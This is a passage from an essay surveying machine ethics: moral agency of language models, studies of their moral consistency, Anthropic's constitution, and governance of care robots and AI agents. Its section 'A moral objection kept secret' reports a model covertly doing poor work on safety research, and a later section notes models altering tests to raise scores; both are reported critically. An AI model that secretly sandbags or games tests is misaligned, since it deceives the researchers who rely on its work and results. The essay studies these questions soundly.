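3. An agent that meets these requirements has the kind of free will that responsibility needs.
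4. Language models meet neither requirement.
5. So language models aren't morally responsible for anything.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about the dog, and if there is no dog she is mistaken. A thermometer reading of 22°C seems to be about something only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is broken rather than mistaken. Keshet calls the woman's intentionality *intrinsic* and the thermometer's *derived*. He says language models' intentionality is also derived, because they learn which words go together without contact with the things the words refer to. He thinks the same is true of models that also process images, because they still rely too heavily on text.

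The other requirement is ownership. Someone who promises to help a friend move house can later recognise that she kept the promise or broke it. Keshet says a model has no point of view from which to do this. It may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, but it cannot reconcile the two. Random sampling makes a model's output harder to predict, but that doesn't make it free, because a free action is one that belongs to the agent. Keshet points out that models that write out their reasoning before answering produce that reasoning by the same process as the answer.

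### Facts about models or a definition of agency?

Keshet is right about randomness, but sampling matters less to the argument than the title suggests. Engineers can remove the randomness by setting a model to take the most probable token every time, and nobody would conclude that the model had started to choose. If anything in a model weighs reasons, it does so while calculating the probabilities, before a token is sampled. Similarly, a judge who studied the evidence and then rolled a die loaded towards acquittal would still have weighed the evidence.

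Keshet also describes training incompletely, saying that sampling plays no part in it. That is true of the first stage, when a model learns to predict human writing, but developers then commonly have the model sample its own answers and reinforce the ones that score well. This doesn't prove that models understand anything, but what a process selects for is a poor guide to what it produces. Evolution, for example, selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to care about truth and fairness.

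The first of several objections Keshet answers draws on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. According to the objection, if this works well enough, the system has them. Keshet replies that a useful prediction doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to the system itself. But people who side with Dennett doubt that there is any fact about what is meaningful to the system beyond the success of such predictions, so the reply restates the disagreement.

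The second objection comes from functionalists, who hold that an internal state with the right role is already a belief. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs isn't enough for agency. Functionalists can accept this, because they also care about the causes inside the system. To answer them, he would need to show that nothing inside a model plays the role of a belief.

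The third objection comes from compatibilists, who think people can be free even if determinism is true, as long as they respond to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard and says models fail it because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. This argument is doubtful, since electrical signals govern human behaviour and people still respond to reasons. But researchers could test Keshet's claim by varying the facts of a case and checking whether the model's advice changes when the relevant ones do.

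The first two replies therefore depend mostly on a definition of agency. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, relies on definition more openly, treating a commitment as a standing within a practice where people challenge and sanction one another. Fenoglio says that no evidence about behaviour could establish this standing. Similarly, a man who shouts a price through the window of an auction house hasn't made a bid, because he hasn't registered, but he may still be able to judge paintings. If commitment works like this, models may lack it and still be morally competent. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the necessary standing.

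### Judging by conduct

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that language models aren't moral agents and asks what they would have to do before people could trust them with morally important work. The answer is a list of ten criteria:

- *Moral concordance*: its conduct fits widely accepted moral norms.
- *Context sensitivity*: it adjusts to the morally relevant details of a situation.
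- *Normative integrity*: it stays faithful to values such as fairness and resists the biases in its data.
- *Metaethical awareness*: it respects the fact that people hold different moral views.
- *Systemic resilience*: it holds up when people try to mislead it.
- *Trustworthiness*: people have good grounds for relying on it.
- *Corrigibility*: people can correct it.
- *Partial transparency*: it gives useful, if incomplete, insight into its reasoning.
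- *Functional autonomy*: it can work independently within ethical limits.
- *Moral imagination*: it can contribute moral ideas that go beyond its training data.

Brophy applies these criteria to a driverless public bus, and reports that ChatGPT-4o already handled the bus's dilemmas impressively. Keshet could accept nearly all of this, since both writers leave responsibility with the people who build and use the system. Brophy calls a system morally competent if it meets the criteria, but they concern acceptable conduct and don't require the system to act for the relevant reasons.

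A model's explanation of a decision may not match the process that produced it, so Brophy would settle for "sound confabulation", meaning an explanation that justifies the decision whether or not it describes the cause. Suppose a self-driving bus waits for a woman on crutches and explains that she needs time to sit down. If it actually waits whenever somebody stands near the rear door, the explanation is sound and will satisfy the passengers. But next week the bus may pull away while a man on crutches is still standing at the front, so even a company that cares only about conduct has a reason to find out why its bus waits.

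### What people think of the advice

People tend to like models' moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by humans and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which. They rated GPT-4's higher on most measures, including trustworthiness. When they were then asked to identify the source, they did better than chance, so GPT-4 failed the original version of the test, in which the machine has to pass for a person.

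In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher who writes the Ethicist column in the New York Times. Americans rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff told Scientific American that the moral reasoning of language models is "way better" than the average person's.

These ratings measure the quality of the text. They count against a sweeping version of Sparrow's view that machines have nothing worthwhile to say about ethics, because readers found the advice helpful when they judged it on its merits. But a reader can't tell from one answer whether the model would give the opposite advice if an irrelevant detail changed. A columnist also writes to entertain and may prefer an interesting answer to the most reassuring one. The studies therefore provide little evidence about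 moral competence, and none about whether anyone could blame the model for bad advice.

### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral competence from moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers for whatever reason. They name three problems in testing for competence.

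The first is that a model may produce a facsimile of moral reasoning. Its training data probably includes the standard dilemmas and philosophers' discussions of them, so a good answer may come from memory. Joshua May, one of the co-authors, told UAB Reporter (2026) that researchers need unfamiliar questions designed to expose a model that guesses what people want to hear.

The second problem is that morality has many dimensions. Lying to one's wife is normally wrong but usually fine if it keeps her birthday party a surprise, while the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details and check that only the relevant ones change the model's response. The third problem is pluralism. Moral norms differ between cultures, so a single list of correct answers is inadequate for a product that people use worldwide, and the co-authors suggest developing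 tests for particular cultures.

May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he says future ones might be. The question is practical as well as philosophical. He and his co-authors think moral competence would be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well in untested situations, such as an unusual decision about organ transplants.

### The same dilemma in different words

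Several studies from 2026 do roughly what the roadmap recommends. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models three dilemmas in which the model plays the agent who must decide. In one, a company has told its support agent to identify customers whose plan doesn't suit them. A confused elderly customer, who once turned down an upgrade for lack of money, might benefit from a more expensive plan. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each dilemma and raised the stakes in five steps, in this case from a trivial extra charge to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran 10,500 trials on each model.

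Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, as one would expect if it counted the cost to the customer as a reason. But at one level of one dilemma, changing only the wording moved the same model's rate of choosing an action by 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, rewording moved the rate by more than 50 points in at least one case.

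The researchers also changed the facts so that everyone involved wanted the same thing. In the dilemma about a financial company, a customer asks how the company uses personal data, and the agent has been told to link to the privacy policy instead of explaining it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always explained it anyway. It kept explaining even when the reasons for doing so had been removed, because the legal team warned that its documents contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online. This makes its behavior look less like a principled commitment to openness.

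Libert and colleagues offer two possible explanations without choosing between them. Each model might have a stable policy that the wording partly obscures, or it might have no policy and only respond to particular strings of words. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma showed much wavering as the stakes rose, which makes it hard to believe that the second explanation holds in every case. But three scripted dilemmas aren't many, and a model with a policy about pensions may not have one about privacy.

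Models' verdicts on everyday quarrels show a similar pattern. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four older models 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, altered the verdict in 7.5% of cases, about as often as asking again with the same text. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because a reader should allow for bias when the injured party tells the story. That reasoning can't justify the largest effect, which came from how the researchers asked for a verdict. Two structured ways of asking, which differed in details such as whether the explanation came before the verdict, led to the same verdict only 68% of the time.

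### Can a model rank wrongs?

Anyone who weighs wrongs against each other should be able to rank them. If they think lying is worse than stealing and stealing is worse than hitting, they should also think lying is worse than hitting. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) described two wrongs at a time to five models and asked which was worse. They used six sets of wrongs, ranging from severe to mild, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

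In 36 of the 60, the model's choices loosely fit a ranking, meaning it gave the higher-ranked wrong in every pair a probability of at least 50%. Only eight met a 90% threshold. Presenting the two wrongs in reverse order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

When the researchers averaged each model's answers, however, four of the five models seemed to have clear and very similar rankings, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. Averaging can create a ranking out of nothing. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

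| | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is worse than stealing | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Stealing is worse than hitting | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Lying is worse than hitting | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the original order, the model gives a circular ranking, with lying above stealing, stealing above hitting, and hitting above lying. In the reversed order, all three comparisons are reversed. The averages put lying first, stealing second and hitting third, although the model never ranked them that way. Many earlier studies of models' moral values averaged the models' answers, so some of the values they reported may be artefacts of averaging.

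Nobody thinks that which of two wrongs is worse depends on which is mentioned first, not even Larry Temkin and the few other philosophers who doubt that "worse than" has to form an ordering. A better defence of the models is that the researchers recorded the first token of each answer, before any reasoning. People might also do badly if they had to answer immediately, and order and wording affect people's moral choices too, as wording does in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

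Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily improve its judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model by having it reward its own moral arguments. It became more decisive, but it also accepted the user's framing of a question more often, 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%. When given each side of a quarrel separately, it still sided with whoever was telling the story in about 44% of cases. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that social framing alone can push models' moral answers in harmful directions.

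These studies all concern moral competence, and they suggest that today's models have some of it, unevenly. Someone whose opinion of a quarrel depended on who told her about it first would still be responding to reasons, but too poorly to be a good adviser. Developers have already replaced many of the models tested, so newer ones may score differently.

### Noticing what matters

Models handle distractions better when they only have to identify the relevant considerations than when they have to make a judgement. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding short emotional stories unrelated to the dilemma could shift models' judgements by more than 30%. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) used stories from the same collection, along with irrelevant details and old chat histories,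 but asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. Although the distractions often changed how many features a model listed, the content stayed much the same, with an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical.

That score is less impressive than it sounds, because lists for unrelated cases scored about 0.61. The researchers also point out that a model could score well by giving every case the same vague list. Still, a much smaller model did far worse, so the test detects some failures.

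In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) defend the models in a similar way. In an earlier study, philosophers wrote marking schemes for moral dilemmas, and leading models' answers earned only about 70% of the marks. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the marking schemes. Those by three leading models contained 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included, and a larger group of models also raised many considerations the philosophers had left out.

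This is good evidence that models can identify what is at stake in a dilemma. But Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, covered 86%, more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its own answers to the dilemmas earned only 54%. Listing considerations seems to be easier than answering well, and a model that can list them may still not act on them.

In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) tested a step between noticing a moral problem and deciding what to do about it. They asked whether models could serve as *moral assistants*, which help people think a problem through instead of deciding for them. Such an assistant has to work out what a value such as loyalty or sanctity requires in a particular situation, then judge whether an action meets that requirement. In one example, a doctor learns that a dying patient wants help to end their life. The assistant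 might reason that sanctity requires the doctor to uphold life, and conclude that helping would violate this requirement.

The researchers tested 18 openly available models, and the best, Qwen 2.5-32B, scored about 62 on a scale with a maximum of 100. When it had to produce the reasoning itself, 97% of its judgements about actions passed, but only 70% of its derivations from values did. Another AI model graded the answers and agreed with human judges only about three-quarters of the time, so the exact figures mean little. The study also left out commercial models and those that reason at length before answering. But the gap makes sense, because it is harder to say what loyalty requires of a doctor than to check whether she has kept a rule. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly studied which values models have and neglected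 whether models can work out what those values require. A moral assistant needs this ability even if nobody would hold it responsible.

### What Anthropic says it is building

Some developers want their models to do more than behave acceptably. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The constitution uses many of the terms that philosophers argue about, so it matters what Anthropic means by them.

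Anthropic uses good *values* to mean genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed list of correct opinions. This describes moral competence, because it concerns why the model acts as well as what it does. *Judgement* is the ability to weigh considerations in situations that rule-writers did not foresee. Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules, which fits McDowell's distrust of mechanical rule-following.

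The constitution also limits that judgement with a few absolute prohibitions, for instance on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. For now, Anthropic also asks Claude to treat not undermining human oversight as a higher priority than its other ethical commitments. Under this rule, Claude could object to a correction but shouldn't resist it. This is a sensible precaution when nobody can reliably check a model's values, though it means Anthropic isn't aiming for complete self-government.

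*Responsibility* has at least two meanings in the document. Anthropic wants Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, which in Heinrichs's terms is a matter of obligation and virtue, like a driver's duty to watch the road. Anthropic also accepts responsibility for its own actions in creating Claude. A company could write both statements and still agree with Keshet that Claude couldn't deserve blame.

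A document like this is evidence of what a company wants, not of what it has built. A model that genuinely cared about a customer should notice when they no longer want an explanation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often didn't. The stated aim is useful mainly because it gives critics something definite to test. If Anthropic had promised only inoffensive answers, a 99-point swing between paraphrases would matter less.

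### A moral objection kept secret

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done poor work on some safety research, and that the poor work was associated with the model's ethical doubts. The association doesn't show that the doubts were the model's reason. Researchers could test this by removing whatever prompted the doubts, keeping the task equally difficult, and seeing whether the quality of the work recovered.

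If a moral reason changed what the model did, and not just what it wrote, then the model acted for a moral reason in a fairly demanding sense. It may still not have acted ethically. Imagine a translator who believes that a contract will cheat the people who sign it. She could refuse the job. If she accepts it and deliberately translates the contract badly, her motive may be just as good, but she deceives her client, and the people she wanted to protect may sign something even worse.

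Secrecy is sometimes justified. A clerk under a murderous regime who "loses" the files of people it wants to arrest acts admirably. He has good reason to hide his objection, because the regime would punish him and give the files to someone else, and because it has no right to his help. A model that doubts whether an experiment is ethical, by contrast, can normally just decline. The researchers also have a good claim to know that it objects, because they may rely on the results to make other models safe. If they mistake sabotage for a real failure, they may give up a method that works.

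Anthropic's constitution also allows Claude to object openly but not to withhold effort in secret. Another advantage of open refusal is that someone can respond to it. The model may have misunderstood the experiment's purpose, and a researcher can explain it only if she knows the model objects.

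## What should machine ethics aim at if the critiques are right?

A model that openly objects to an experiment does roughly what many researchers in machine ethics hope for, which is to notice a moral problem and respond sensibly. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that nobody has given a good reason to build such machines. They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons about moral questions, and not only about safety, without a person's help at the time. This is close to Moor's explicit ethical agent, so it needn't be a moral agent in the strict sense. They want engineers to build "safe robots" instead, and they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

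An everyday case can test this proposal and its rivals. Suppose Edith, who is 82, lives alone with a care robot that reminds her to take the daily blood pressure tablet her doctor prescribed. One morning she refuses because the tablets make her dizzy, and she asks the robot not to tell anyone. Should it report the missed dose?

### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to the reasons machine ethicists usually give for building moral machines. Formosa and Ryan answer each objection in *Making Moral Machines*.

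| Reason to build them | Van Wynsberghe and Robbins | Formosa and Ryan |
|---|---|---|
| They are inevitable | A machine can work where lives are at stake without making moral decisions | Some decisions, such as a car's in an emergency, come too fast for a human |
| They would prevent harm | Safety features do that | Safety isn't enough when a robot must choose whom to protect |
| Complex robots are unpredictable | Then restrict where they operate | Keeping driverless cars in special zones would cost lives elsewhere |
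| The public would trust them | It is unclear whether people should trust the robot, its designers or the process | People can trust all three, but moral reasoning may raise or lower that trust |
| They would prevent misuse | It is often unclear what counts as misuse | A machine that can't consider the question won't do better |
| They would reason better than people | Nobody has an agreed standard for judging this, and people might lose their moral skills | A car has time to weigh a choice that a driver makes by instinct |
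| Building them teaches us about morality | People don't reason by ethical theories | It can reveal principles that experts use without stating them |

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight machine ethicists and commentators also reply to the critics. They all think the research is worthwhile, but they disagree about nearly every reason for it. Winfield, for example, sides with the critics on inevitability. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack, while the operator still makes the decisions. Fabio Fossa answers that Corti only gives advice, and that a machine that completely replaced the operators would have to take over their moral judgements too.

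For Edith, the argument about harm matters most. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that engineers made lawnmowers safer with guards and lift doors safer with sensors, without giving either any ethics. Formosa and Ryan agree that this is enough for toasters, but they describe three kinds of case in which safety isn't enough: when someone will come to harm unless the robot acts, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with something else of value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine. Fossa imagines an extreme case of the last kind, in which a very weak but clear-headed patient decides to stop eating. When her robot carefully goes on feeding her, she has a serious complaint even though the robot is perfectly safe.

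These cases show that people want more than safety from a robot, but they do not show that the robot has to reason about ethics. Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, says that the designers of today's care robots can do the moral reasoning themselves and give the robot rules that link facts to actions. Formosa and Ryan's simplest example of an artificial moral agent is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the lane with fewer, because this maximises happiness. A car programmed only to swerve towards the lane with fewer pedestrians would hit the same people.

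Moral reasoning becomes useful when situations vary too much for designers to list. Edith might refuse her tablet because she is dizzy, because she is confused, or because a neighbour told her it was poison, and the robot should respond differently to each. Susan and Michael Anderson have been developing a robot for this kind of work. It weighs duties such as respecting the patient's wishes, following the doctor's instructions and looking for signs of incapacity, using a principle learned from cases on which ethicists agree. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons wouldn't let a machine act alone. That seems a sensible limit, but it would exclude Formosa and Ryan's favourite example, the car that must choose whom to hit.

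The Andersons and Adam Poulsen also give the shortage of human carers as a reason. If nobody can visit Edith, her only alternative to a robot with imperfect judgement may be to go without help.

The other reasons are weaker. Formosa and Ryan admit that a robot with moral principles might deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine, which would not make it more trustworthy. Winfield reports that he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one by changing less than one line of code, so building ethics into a machine can create a new way to misuse it. He also concluded from experiments with a simple robot that it is a fallacy to expect robots to resolve moral dilemmas better than humans do. The Andersons say their program MedEthEx found a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. If so, that is a good reason to do the research, but researchers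 can learn such things without selling robots.

Philosophers who follow Aristotle have a more basic objection. In Aristotle's ethics, a voluntary act originates in an agent who knows what he is doing. Aristotle also separates action, which is good when someone acts well, from production, which is good when the product is good. On this view, a care robot only produces things, such as reminders and reports, for purposes that other people set. However useful it is, it can't be virtuous, so artificial moral agents can't be built. Robots that make moral decisions are also not inevitable, because people choose whether to put robots in that position, just as they choose whether to lay landmines.

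Part of this repeats the objection from design. If the critique is right, Edith's robot is a product, but someone still has to decide what a good product does when she refuses her tablet. An Aristotelian can therefore accept Formosa and Ryan's advice to consider each use of a robot separately, which resembles Aristotle's practical wisdom.

A moratorium was easier to imagine in 2019, when the only explicit ethical agents, according to Winfield, were a few laboratory prototypes. Today, a care robot with a language model can discuss Edith's right to refuse treatment, even if no one asked for that ability. The open questions are how to describe such a machine, what to let it decide, and who is responsible for it. People who accept some of the critiques can choose among four courses.

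### Keep the concepts and deny that machines meet them

Sparrow, Véliz and Johnson would all say that Edith's robot isn't a moral agent. Anyone who agrees accepts that no machine fits the concept of moral agency and doesn't revise the concept to include machines. The manufacturer would then have to stop advertising a robot that "cares". If the robot told the doctor and Edith's daughter asked why, a person at the care service would have to explain, and "the robot thought it best" wouldn't be an acceptable answer.

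This course is easy to take, but it offers no guidance on whether the robot should report the dose. The name "safe robot" makes things worse because, as Fossa points out, it leaves no way to describe what is wrong with a robot that betrays a confidence without injuring anyone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves say that ethics can't be reduced to safety. The denial also needs a reason that doesn't rule out the doctor.

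### Revise the concepts so that some machines meet them

Floridi and Sanders revised the concept of moral agency by dropping mental states from its conditions. Müller thinks that artificial entities challenge several common notions in ethics and that it can be useful to understand these notions apart from the human case. Revision can fix a concept that is inconsistent or empty, because philosophers can drop whichever condition causes the problem. For example, if nobody has free will, a concept of moral agency that doesn't require it would still apply to someone.

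Philosophers would have to say which conditions they had dropped, and developers would have to show that their machines met the rest. Edith's robot, for example, would have to treat a confused refusal differently from a clear-headed one.

Revising the concept of a moral agent without renaming it creates a new ambiguity, because other people still use the term in its old sense. If a brochure calls the robot a moral agent, Edith's daughter may reasonably conclude that it can take the blame, and a careless care service would be happy for her to think so.

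### Replace them with narrower terms

Narrower terms are the natural remedy for ambiguity. Fossa would avoid the word "agent" and speak of "morally sensitive" tools that carry out functions by themselves, within limits that matter morally to the people who design and use them. The proposal to call machines "independent" instead of autonomous also narrows the terms, as does Heinrichs's division of responsibility into parts.

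Anyone who writes contracts, manuals or regulations would have to change their wording. The care service would say that the robot gives reminders by itself and contacts the surgery after two missed doses, rather than that it acts autonomously. It would also replace the question of who is responsible with the questions of who can justify the two-dose setting, who pays if Edith collapses, and who must correct the software.

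The descriptions get longer, and new words can mislead as easily as old ones. "Sensitive" suggests feelings at least as strongly as "agent" suggests a will. Precise language can't settle whether two missed doses is the right number, but it lets Edith or her doctor see the number and object to it.

### Stop asking about the machine and regulate the people

The last option responds to the criticism that talk of machine agency does harm by helping people escape blame. It requires legislators, companies and owners to act differently, without anyone having to settle what the robot is. In one version, Gogoshin proposes that everyone with a legitimate stake in a system should approve it before anyone uses it.

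Some lawyers start from existing rules for people who act on behalf of others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the common law of agency to AI agents, along with economists' work on what goes wrong when one party relies on another. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) draws on agency law to find likely problems, then looks at how computer science can solve them.

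Agency law suggests asking whom Edith's robot works for. If it works for her, telling the doctor against her wishes looks disloyal, but if it works for the doctor, keeping quiet does. Erica Neely, one of the eight who replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, makes a similar point about a robot whose elderly owner asks for a fourth glass of wine. If the owner has accepted the robot as a guardian of her health, it should probably refuse, but if it is only there to help with physical tasks, it should fetch the wine. A company that sells the robot to a health service and introduces it to Edith as "your companion" has left open whom it works for, and she may find out only when her doctor rings about something the robot reported.

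### Authorized agency

Schiavi's essay in Undark works out this course in some detail, under the name *authorized agency*. It has four parts:

- An *authority envelope* sets out what the agent may do, to whom, with what data and under what constraints. Permission to "use email" is too vague. Edith's robot might have permission to send the surgery messages about missed doses and nothing else, and an instruction to stop and ask its owner in certain circumstances.
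- A *human-of-record* is a publicly named person who authorised the envelope and answers for what the agent does, even outside it. "The team" doesn't count.
- *Interrupt authority* is the owner's absolute right to pause or disable the agent, without having to bargain with it or fear a penalty from an institution.
- An *answerability chain* makes it possible to trace what the agent did back to the person who authorised it.

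Schiavi, who works in intensive care, takes from medicine the idea of *moral residue*, the sense of responsibility that stays with someone after a justified decision when no option was fully satisfactory. An agent can write that it is sorry, but he thinks it can't bear this residue, so a person must. If Edith's robot keeps quiet and she has a stroke, a named person would have to face her family.

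Engineers already have designs for the answerability chain. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes credentials that let a website verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes checking every action, at the time of the request, against the agent's identity and delegated authority. If Matplotlib had accepted contributions only from agents with such credentials, Shambaugh might have known whom to contact, but the operator could still have let Rathbun publish the attack on its own blog. Such a check also can't establish whether Edith's robot should message her doctor, only that it is allowed to.

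The human-of-record is harder to get right. Like Kiener's careful lorry driver, that person may owe an explanation without deserving blame, and Schiavi doesn't clearly separate these. A company could also name a nurse who has never seen the software. Schiavi insists that the person's authority must be real, but a nurse who can switch the robot off may have no power over how its developers trained it.

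The authority to interrupt the robot belongs to its owner, who may not be Edith, the person it watches. She might have the strongest reason to want it off for an afternoon, but her needs can also count against switching it off if it is the only thing in the flat that would detect a fall.

Envelopes also go out of date. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that delegation requires rules for maintaining an agent's permissions as its work changes. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* adds that authority can be valid when someone grants it but no longer valid when the agent uses it. It proposes that systems track whether the person who granted the authority can still change or withdraw it. Suppose Edith agreed two years ago that the robot should tell nobody about missed doses, and has since developed dementia.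 The permission is still on file, but she may no longer be able to reconsider it.

A robot instructed to stop and ask still needs machine ethics, because it has to recognise when to stop. It must distinguish Edith's dizziness from confusion, and her complaint about a tablet from a wish to die. Rules about people can't do this for it. So machine ethics could reasonably aim for moral competence within a limited job. The machine would notice what matters morally, handle the cases people have settled, and hand over the rest. It wouldn't have to deserve blame or govern itself. This aim also suits today's language models, which seem better at identifying what is at stake than at judging what to do.

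### Which choices should go to a human?

In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents and asked what they imply for teams whose agents write software. They marked 847 passages and sorted them into eight themes, including responsibility, delegation and the nature of AI agency.

Cheong and colleagues point out that many moral choices look like technical details. A coding agent that adds a feature to a program also decides how long the feature keeps people's data and whether it works with a screen reader. If a developer approves the change without noticing these choices, perhaps nobody made them deliberately. They connect this with *ethical fading*, a psychologists' term for losing sight of the moral side of a decision. Suppose a coding agent writes the reminder software for Edith's robot and sets it to alert the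 surgery after one missed dose. That choice is a single digit in the code, and a reviewer could confirm that the alert works without asking whether patients would want it.

Cheong and colleagues make five recommendations. A team should specify which kinds of choice an agent must refer to a human, and have the agent list every choice its instructions left open. It should keep the agent's changes small enough for someone to read, since approving a change isn't the same as controlling it. It should back up written instructions with automatic checks, because a sentence in a settings file doesn't enforce what the team wants. It should watch for changes to the tests, because some models have altered tests to raise their scores. And it should record who approved what, so that an accident report can name a person instead of saying "the agent decided".

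The last recommendation lets a team make an engineering decision without settling whether an agent can really decide anything, because the team needs a name in either case. But Cheong and colleagues say that nobody has tested the recommendations with software teams, and some of the papers behind them are about different systems, such as negotiation chatbots and AI companions. Referring choices to people also takes up their time, and a doctor who is sent forty choices a day by her patients' robots will soon approve them without reading them.

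Asking a human is sometimes wrong. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to work in only one folder and finds an exposed password in a file outside it. Telling the team seems best, since it does no harm and leaves the repair to them. But Edith's robot can't ask the surgery whether to tell them about her tablet, because the question would itself tell them about it.

A human has to make that choice earlier, and the obvious person is Edith. When the robot arrives, she and her doctor could agree that it will not report a single missed dose unless she seems confused, and that it will warn her before it tells anyone. They could review the agreement every few months, in case her health has changed or she has changed her mind. On the morning she refuses, the robot would not tell the surgery. It would suggest that she mention the dizziness herself and remind her what will happen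 if she refuses again tomorrow. In his reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins in Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield says that an ethical care robot should be able to answer the question "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?", and Edith would already know the answer because she had helped to choose it.
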